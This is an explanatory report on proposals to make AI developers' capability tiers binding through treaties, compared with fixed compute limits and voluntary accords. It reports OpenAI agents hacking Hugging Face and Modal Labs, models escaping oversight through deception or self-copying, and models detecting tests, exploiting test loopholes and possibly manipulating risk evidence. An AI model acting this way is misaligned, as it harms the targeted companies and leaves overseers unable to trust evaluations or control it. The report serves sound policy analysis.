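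The companies have since gained some of the experience he hoped for. They have had to decide what to do when a test is inconclusive, and Anthropic found that fixed lists of tests and controls soon went out of date. Their experience offers much less guidance on the parts specific to a treaty, such as warning a rival government about a model or accepting that government's view that the model has crossed a threshold.

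Tiers also give developers and governments time to prepare. A developer that expects its models to reach a threshold in a few years can start hiring security staff now. Governments could use the same period to train inspectors and pass the laws they would need.

Supporters further argue that tiers can keep up with the technology, because a threshold that describes an ability covers any model with that ability, regardless of who built it or how they trained it. The treaty could also be flexible. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe a proposal by the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas for a framework convention, a treaty that starts with general obligations and adds detail through later agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention works this way. States could put the stepped structure in the main treaty and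 the thresholds in protocols, which they could revise more easily. Because such a treaty might remain too vague, Villalobos and Maas recommend listing the expected protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them.

Karnofsky thought it was probably too early for governments to prescribe particular commitments, and he warned that if extremely dangerous AI abilities arrived within a few years, the commitments might not be good enough to contain them. He also thought they suited a small number of possible catastrophes better than harms that build up through many lesser incidents. A treaty on tiers would therefore cover weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control more naturally than, say, the gradual spread of false information.

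### Who would set the thresholds

Supporters differ on how much of the companies' work to keep. Some would copy the tiers largely as they stand and make developers' existing promises binding. Karnofsky's timetable leans this way, since regulators would build on commitments that companies had shown to be practical. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece, likewise sets out a path from voluntary pledges between laboratories to binding rules and an international enforcement body.

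Copying the developers' tiers into binding duties would be quick, and developers would already have many of the staff and tests they need. But it would let each developer keep judging its own models. Negotiators would also have to choose a definition wherever the frameworks differ, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do on automated research.

The alternative is to keep the steps but let outsiders set the thresholds and judge the evidence. Karnofsky himself wanted governments to regulate developers "more strictly than how they would regulate themselves". Anthropic's current policy favours outside judgement, and the company would also let third parties decide which developers must analyse their risks. The policy also favours harmonised national rules, which are meant to stop governments from attracting developers by accepting weaker proof. In the meantime, Anthropic suggests that auditors and standards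 bodies could do some of this work by voluntary agreement.

Anthropic also identifies a benefit that only a shared regime could bring. At its highest threshold, for automated research, it recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Parties to such a regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. If the United States and China both joined, their developers could in theory spend less on defending against each other, but either government would need great confidence in the regime before allowing that.

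Outside judgement suits a duty between states better than copying does, because no government would have to rely on a foreign company's opinion of its own product. But states would have to create many of the organisations and procedures for it. Anthropic describes its own plans for public outside review as an experiment because none of these are well established.

### What governments agreed at Seoul

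States took a first step towards common thresholds at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, when ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that governments had a role in identifying the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. The UK government said this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

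The ministers named two kinds of AI ability that could pose severe risks. One was meaningfully helping non-state groups develop, make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was an AI system's ability or tendency to escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Companies' tiers cover similar dangers, so governments and developers already described the problem in much the same terms.

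The ministers did not agree on the other parts of a tier. Their statement contains no test, deadline or procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and no state promised to require a particular safeguard or a pause. The ministers recognised their role in setting up frameworks to manage risk from "commercially or publicly available" models, which might exclude military systems and models that a company uses only internally.

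China took part in the discussions, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that China was not part of the agreement. The signatories included the United States, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so support went well beyond Europe. If China had not accepted a threshold, however, American developers could argue that it did not limit their main foreign rivals.

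The ministers had aimed to have proposals by the summit in France, which took place in 2025. Another summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026. In September 2026, The Korea Times piece reported that there was still no common benchmark for deciding when a model was powerful enough to call for extra caution. The Seoul statement therefore shows that many governments accepted the idea of shared thresholds, but it is weak evidence that they could agree on one.

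Some scientists had begun the same discussion without their governments. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing that Karnofsky cites as exploring ideas similar to if-then commitments. The scientists could not commit any state, but their statement, like the later Shanghai framework, suggests that Chinese experts would find a stepped approach familiar.

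### The conditional AI safety treaty

Scholefield and colleagues went further in March 2025 and outlined a treaty that would let governments stop a company from developing a model. They called it conditional because most of its duties would apply only to models above a threshold, and a pause would depend on what inspectors found.

The threshold would be the amount of computing power, or compute, used to train a model, rather than an ability the model has. Regulators would count the training run's floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual arithmetic steps. More training compute tends to produce a more capable model, though the relationship is imperfect. Regulators can also measure compute more easily than danger, and the necessary chips are easier to track because few companies supply them.

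The proposal leaves the compute threshold and the method of calculation to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. Thresholds in earlier proposals for international agreements ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Any threshold would need frequent revision, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less compute. The institutes could add other measures if compute proved too crude.

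A model above the threshold would face three kinds of audit:

- **Model audits.** Safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to some or all of its inner workings.
- **Security audits.** Accredited private firms could check how well the developer protects the model from theft.
- **Governance audits.** Such firms could also examine how the developer manages risk and whether its staff take safety seriously.

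The institutes might also require a safety case showing that risks are below a stated numerical level. As a precedent, the proposal cites the US nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the yearly frequency of reactor core damage below one in 10,000.

The institutes would have to be convinced that a model did not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. If they decided that it did, the treaty's member states would have to ensure that the developer paused. Public experts would thus judge the risk and governments would enforce the result, whereas company frameworks usually give both powers to the same executives. Ideally the rules would also cover government and military models. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research laboratory, as some rival plans would.

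Their design has fewer steps than most company frameworks. Close supervision begins at the compute threshold, and a pause follows if the risk is unacceptable. They also review a plan by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others that is closer to a tiered system. Above a "tolerable" level of risk, only a joint international laboratory could develop a model. Above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could do so until adequate controls existed.

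The outline doesn't specify which institute would have the final word. Secrecy may prevent an institute from running the most sensitive tests on foreign models, so the institutes would need to accept each other's results. An American body might judge American models, for example, and other governments would have to trust it to report bad news about a leading national company. China had no official national institute when the proposal appeared, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

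To be effective, the treaty would need both the United States and China. According to The Korea Times, the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 percent, so an agreement between the two could cover about nine-tenths of that capacity. Scholefield and colleagues accept that politicians and the public may have to see AI risks differently before a treaty is possible, and that people may respond only to evidence of actual harm.

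### Calls from inside the industry in 2026

Such evidence arrived in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in at Hugging Face and said that its agents had also hacked a second company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). About a week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total soon passed 1,200.

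The signatories quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* argue that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

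The signatories asked for preparation. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they did not call for a stop or a pause. They also did not ask states to accept a threshold or a duty. An escalation duty could be one of the tools they had in mind, but a signatory might equally prefer a fixed limit or a voluntary arrangement.

Governments were already restricting models because of what they could do. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been unavailable for several weeks because of export controls. Officials then found abilities like those that had led to these restrictions in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had to delay the model's full release and divide it into restricted tiers. These episodes support one part of the case for a treaty by showing that a state can impose a stepped response on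 a developer, but they did not require a common threshold or another government's agreement.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He did not want training to stop. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

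Amodei's plan has three steps, and governments have more to do at each one. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to support this step, because some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's. He also wanted to keep restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that a slowdown would not let it overtake the United States and its allies.

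Amodei asked governments for legislation, support for industry agreements and diplomacy. His three steps do not amount to an escalation duty, which would oblige a state to act on a finding about one model. A limit on the rate of progress also differs from a tier, because it could slow a developer whose models had not reached any dangerous threshold.

Critics objected to both the proposal's author and its treatment of China. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. This criticism gives supporters of a treaty another reason to have outsiders make the judgement. Falcucci, in a letter to the Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argued that China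 was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei had called it authoritarian and a grave danger. Falcucci recommended starting from the vulnerability both sides share, as in the Cold War's Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei had mentioned.

The initial political response was discouraging. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to principles for AI legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them.

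## Two opposing views: fixed limits agreed in advance, or tiers left voluntary

Proposals to make developers' tiers binding on states face two opposing objections. Some AI safety researchers think tiers take effect too late, and want governments to limit AI development before anyone can build a dangerous model. The Trump administration would rather let companies regulate themselves, and developers have defended their freedom to revise thresholds as they learn more.

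### Why a tier might act too late

A developer can test a model only after at least partly training it. If the test reveals a dangerous ability, the weights already exist and someone could steal them. Strong security might still contain a model that is dangerous because of its advice. It helps less if the danger comes from the model's own actions, because these can begin during the test, as they did when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. A capable model might also hide its abilities from testers.

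Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on extreme risks from AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that tries to avoid this problem (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). They would rather limit models by their abilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before training, so they limit the computing power used in training instead.

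They also argue that waiting makes a later halt harder. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how developers train new ones, which requires more invasive supervision. If the model can do AI research, it may find more efficient methods that make any limit on computing power less effective. In the meantime, AI chips spread to more places and governments may build secret facilities.

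The MIRI researchers mainly fear superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think it could plausibly lead to human extinction, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of this unacceptable. But they expect that humanity could probably survive a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI as a tool. Someone who worries mainly about novices with biological weapons therefore has less reason to reject tiers than the researchers do, because a late response to that danger could still save many lives.

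### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Under Article I, a state may not develop or deploy superintelligence, or try to, and must prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Because nobody knows how much further progress would produce superintelligence, the article also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it. Later articles define these activities, mainly by the FLOP used in a training run.

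The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. Models that already exist when the treaty takes effect could stay in use, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. If a developer exceeds a limit without permission, the treaty presumes that the developer was trying to build superintelligence, so other states do not have to prove intent.

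These limits would be severe and take effect immediately. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues point out that states have accepted limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

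To enforce the limits, states would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could complete a 10²² FLOP training run in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Someone with a small, undeclared group of chips could therefore do some unapproved training but would struggle to reach the banned level.

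A limit on computing power also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP in four years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴), only slightly above the level where monitoring begins. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general AI models more capable. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but see no other way to make the limit last.

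### Who would supervise the limits

The treaty's Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Both would have to agree to any new decision, and either could veto decisions by a technical body that runs the system day to day. Before a training run in the monitored range, a developer would have to give the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the computing power. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and would also check that it used only methods on an approved list.

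If the United States and China could not agree to raise the MIRI limit, it would stay where it was. But under a treaty on tiers, if they disagreed about whether a model had reached a tier, the developer might be free to continue unless the treaty required it to wait. If the treaty did require this, however, either government could block a harmless project in the other country by withholding approval.

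Even this design relies partly on tests. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour during an approved run, the technical body can order a pause. But the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP does not depend on anyone noticing such signs.

### When a fixed limit should end

Scher and colleagues think a halt might last for decades. They suggest that states could lift it once researchers had a several-year record of solving AI control problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. They leave the exact conditions open.

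Finke (2026), in the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a treaty between China and the members of NATO that limits training compute and raises the limit in steps. The eight sets of agreements Finke reviewed, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the climate, offered little guidance because none had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mostly set rules for a state that wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

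Finke then graded seven possible conditions for relaxing the limit. The four criteria were how accurately a condition tracks the real danger, how easily states could verify that someone had met it, how much freedom it leaves each state, and how well it has worked in earlier treaties.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
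| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| An absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions the parties write later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

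Only progress in safety and preparedness scores high for accuracy, but states would struggle to define it. They could, for example, require that determined testers fail to make a model produce harmful output. In one study that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours on a system, and none defeated it in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. States that had accepted the first trial as proof would have relaxed the treaty's limit too soon.

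Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a large AI data centre. The notice period is meant to let the parties respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up. A fixed end date is risky because developers that expect the treaty to lapse may spend the five years preparing to expand.

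Finke also considers limits based on what a model can do, as in the companies' frameworks. These would target the danger directly, so states might not need separate conditions for relaxing them. But nobody has yet defined ability levels that would withstand deliberate manipulation, and states may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to restrict. Finke therefore prefers a compute limit, but suggests that developers turn their conditions for releasing a model into conditions for relaxing a treaty. The companies' tiers would then help states decide when to loosen restrictions rather than when to impose them.

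### Fixed limits need agreement on the danger now

The main difficulty with MIRI's plan is that governments would have to make large sacrifices before they agreed that the danger was real. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and risking the exposure of sensitive information to inspectors. They also judged in mid-2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding the limits as political support grows.

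An if-then duty largely avoids this problem for dangers that are still remote, such as superintelligence, but MIRI's researchers trust a late test least for those dangers. The conditional AI safety treaty combines the two approaches, because supervision starts at a compute threshold but a pause depends on what inspectors find.

### The case for voluntary tiers

Developers argue for flexibility by pointing to how often they have had to correct their own frameworks. Anthropic, for example, has dropped its fixed tests and numerical safety margin, and it revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026.

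A company can make such a correction as soon as its leaders approve it, but amending a treaty may require the consent of many governments, and some might prefer to keep a faulty threshold that burdens a rival. A poor threshold could therefore last for years, restricting harmless models or letting dangerous ones through. States can also be slow to make updates they have already promised. Finke notes that the parties to the Paris Agreement were due to submit new climate plans in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

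Treaty drafters could reduce this problem by letting experts change the details. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a compute threshold immediately if delay would threaten security, but after thirty days the United States and China would both have to approve the change. This works well enough for a numerical threshold, but a technical official would have a harder time rewriting a description of what a novice can do with a model's help, because the new wording could change which companies had to stop.

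The other argument is about competition between states. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If a treaty stopped an American developer for longer than that and China secretly kept going, the United States could lose its lead. If both countries kept to the treaty, neither would gain on the other, so the strength of this argument depends on whether they could detect cheating.

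Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A treaty that copied the largest developers' tiers might protect those developers in this way, because they already have the staff and procedures to comply.

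### The White House Accord

The US government chose a voluntary approach on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump vowed that day not to "stifle" the technology and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

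The accord asks each company for four layers of control, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and make sure the company fixes any problems.
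- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation assesses whether the safeguards work as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the controls and receive the reports of both internal and external reviewers.

None of these layers links a particular ability to a particular response, so the accord does not create tiers. The companies can keep using their existing frameworks for that. The requirement for an external evaluator goes further than many of those frameworks, but each company could satisfy it differently. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method. Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

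Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. It allows for its measures to become laws or regulations later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, although both companies have safety frameworks.

### What followed the accord

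On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the group's charter, adopted at its first meeting on 15 October, gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The group asked the president's science advisers for a report on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of and accountability for models. According to a White House account, the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

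The task force also began work on carrying out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force and will help run a working group on the accord. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported that he told CNBC the first meeting had set out a "protocol and path" for ensuring that the companies implement it. Another member, Emil Michael, will build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and similar problems. The force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Unlike a tier, which is meant to prompt action before an incident occurs, such a system responds to incidents.

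Voluntary terms may still have legal consequences within the United States. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that such commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that never signed. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and the task force is considering whether existing liability laws could hold them accountable for wrongdoing. In June, Trump also ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The United States can change all these measures without asking another government.

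Washington has been similarly cautious in its talks with Beijing. In September, American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency system for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping promised more cooperation on AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but announced no major breakthrough. The United States had tightened its controls on chip exports to China only days earlier.

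These talks cover only part of an escalation duty, the notice one state gives another. A notification system would be easier to agree on than a common tier, because neither government would have to stop a company from doing anything. The delay in setting one up suggests that even this is difficult.

### Whether voluntary terms would last

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which may be when other countries most need it to be kept. Before signing the accord, Anthropic had given up its unconditional promise to pause. If a signatory now ignored the accord, no foreign government, including China's, would have a treaty right to object.

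It is too early to know how companies will behave under the accord, and the evidence from the day of the signing is mixed. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions". Companies may therefore accept some costs without a legal duty, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

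States can abandon treaties too. Finke's review includes the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and North Korea's from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, a withdrawal that many countries still do not recognise. But a state that leaves a treaty usually has to give months of notice and often has to explain why. This gives other governments time to respond, whereas a company can drop a voluntary promise without warning them.

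### The facts in dispute

Supporters of binding tiers, fixed limits and voluntary tiers all want to avoid a catastrophe, but they disagree about several matters that evidence could help settle:

- **Can an outsider tell that a model has reached a tier?** If not, binding tiers would leave governments dependent on developers, and a limit on computing power would be easier to apply.
- **Have developers taken the steps they promised?** A good record would strengthen the case for leaving tiers voluntary.
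- **Why have developers rewritten their promises?** Changes that corrected mistakes would support flexibility, while changes that avoided costs would support binding rules.
- **Would a duty to pause survive competition?** A developer or state may not stop if it expects a rival to continue.
- **What have existing laws achieved?** The European Union and some US states have already put parts of the frameworks into law, so their experience may show whether legal force makes the tiers stricter or merely requires companies to follow their own terms.
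- **Can a state answer for a private company's tiers?** A government may be unable to guarantee what a developer does, even if it supervises the developer carefully.
- **Could states check each other's compliance?** Both binding tiers and fixed limits depend on this, and the fear of falling behind a rival is strongest if they could not.

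## Whether an outsider can tell that a tier has been reached

An escalation duty begins with a finding that a model has reached a tier. If only the developer can make that finding, other governments have to take its word, and its home state has no duty if the developer says nothing. To make the finding themselves, outsiders need a threshold precise enough for two honest people to apply in the same way and tests whose results they trust, but they rarely have either under the present frameworks.

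### What an outsider can learn from the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, graded the texts of twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm promise earned more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

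Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted, on every criterion, the best practice any of the twelve had written down would score 54%, three times the median, so most developers could improve a great deal by copying one another.

| Area | Median | Best single developer | Best practices combined |
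|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identification: which dangers to look for | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysis: tolerable risk and thresholds | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

A treaty's triggers would come from the last row, where even the combined best practices reach only 39%. The researchers suggest this is because companies can borrow risk committees and auditors from banking or aviation, but the methods for measuring the risk of frontier AI may not exist yet. If so, a treaty could make developers adopt better governance fairly quickly, but a reliable trigger would have to wait until someone develops those methods.

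Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Two of them specify the size of the harms they want to prevent. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. OpenAI's is death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither company states what chance of such an event would be too high, so even an outsider who knew that a model added a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each year could not tell whether the company was within its own limit.

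Aviation regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data from experience and understand how aircraft fail, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on thresholds. AI developers have no comparable record, so most describe a model's abilities instead of estimating the risk. These descriptions are often vague. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help was meaningful.

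An outsider might still be able to judge by examining the model, but developers promise little access. None of the twelve developers scored above 25% for letting third parties check or contribute to its testing methods. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest for letting others repeat their tests, at 50% and 25%, but both kept the right to decide whether to allow it. All twelve scored zero for promising that outside evaluators could report without interference. G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic commissions a similar review about once a year, but it covers procedure, not whether the company's conclusions were right.

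These scores measure companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company with a short framework may score lower than a careless one with a long framework. The researchers checked only whether a framework described a practice, so a developer could earn marks for a clear threshold that it had set dangerously high. Scoring required judgement, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework that came third. AI Lab Watch, which also looks at other evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. An expert with full access to a model might therefore be able to tell that it has reached a tier when someone reading only the framework could not.

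### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to write a trigger that an outside expert could apply. The company has put a lot of effort into the definition and has published its reasons for changing it.

In October 2024, Anthropic defined the threshold as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, or to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning the growth of effective compute. In March 2025 the company split these into two thresholds. By 10 February 2026 it had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower one, but it added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

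Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the comparison with an entry-level researcher. Anthropic would now treat the threshold as met when a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Outsiders could at least debate this baseline by referring to a shared history. But readers soon noticed that the phrase could mean doubling either overall AI progress or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity may not double progress, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power to run their experiments.

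Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, uses overall progress as its measure. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold (3 × 3). If the rate of progress doubled, effective compute would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

The same revision replaced the historical baseline with Anthropic's estimate of how fast progress would be if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. Suppose an inspector finds that effective compute grew 27-fold in a year. If it would have grown 9-fold without AI's help, the rate of progress has risen by only half, and the model is below the threshold. But if the easy improvements had run out and it would have grown only about 5.2-fold without AI, the rate has doubled (5.2 × 5.2 ≈ 27), and the model has crossed the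 threshold. The inspector can't determine which is true, because nobody can observe the same company spending the same year without AI.

In July 2026 Anthropic added a second comparison. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant contributions from AI. If that rate was 9-fold a year, growth must reach 81-fold (9 × 9), so 27-fold is too little whatever anyone believes growth would have been that year without AI. This gives outsiders a past figure to check. But a model has to pass both comparisons, so the company's estimate of growth without AI can still determine the result. If growth reached 81-fold but the company thought it would have managed 10-fold without AI, it could conclude that the threshold was 100-fold (10 × 10) and had not been reached.

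The cause of the acceleration also matters. If a company bought enough chips to increase its computing power 27-fold in a year while its algorithms improved threefold, the combined gain would also be 81-fold (27 × 3), but the model would not have crossed the threshold. It probably would have if computing power had tripled and AI systems had made the algorithms 27 times as efficient. An outsider who saw only the new model's capabilities could not distinguish the two cases. An inspector would need the company's records of its computing power, staff and experiments, and would then have to decide how much of the improvement was due to AI.

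A model can also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Although this condition is easier to picture, it is no easier to observe, because the company is unlikely to test it by replacing them all.

The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. Anthropic wrote in July that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. Outside reviewers do not solve the problem, because crossing the threshold can make their review compulsory only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed it.

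### Why tests leave doubt

Thresholds for weapons can also be hard to test, though they look easier because they describe a task that a person might carry out with a model's help. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it.

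In biology, the developer's models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily. These tests were useful when models failed them, because a model that cannot answer questions about handling a pathogen is unlikely to guide a novice through the work. Once nearly every new model passes, the test no longer distinguishes dangerous models from those that are only knowledgeable. Passing does not prove that a model is dangerous, because making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

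A better test would measure what people can do in a laboratory with a model's help. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. States that waited for laboratory evidence under a treaty would therefore often be judging a model that its developer had already replaced.

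Low scores are becoming less reassuring too. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, so evaluators can miss a dangerous ability. A model that exploits a loophole can earn a high score without doing the intended task, which can lead evaluators to overestimate its ability.

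In its July policy, Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. The problem could be worst at the automated-research threshold, where AI systems might do much of the research behind the company's risk assessment. Anthropic recommends that developers at this stage carefully consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. An outside evaluator would have the same problem, usually with less time and less knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

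### A duty that begins with doubt

Under precautionary activation, a developer that can't show that its model is below a threshold applies the stronger safeguards, which reverses the burden of proof. A company may therefore announce that it "cannot rule out" that its model has crossed the threshold without claiming that it has.

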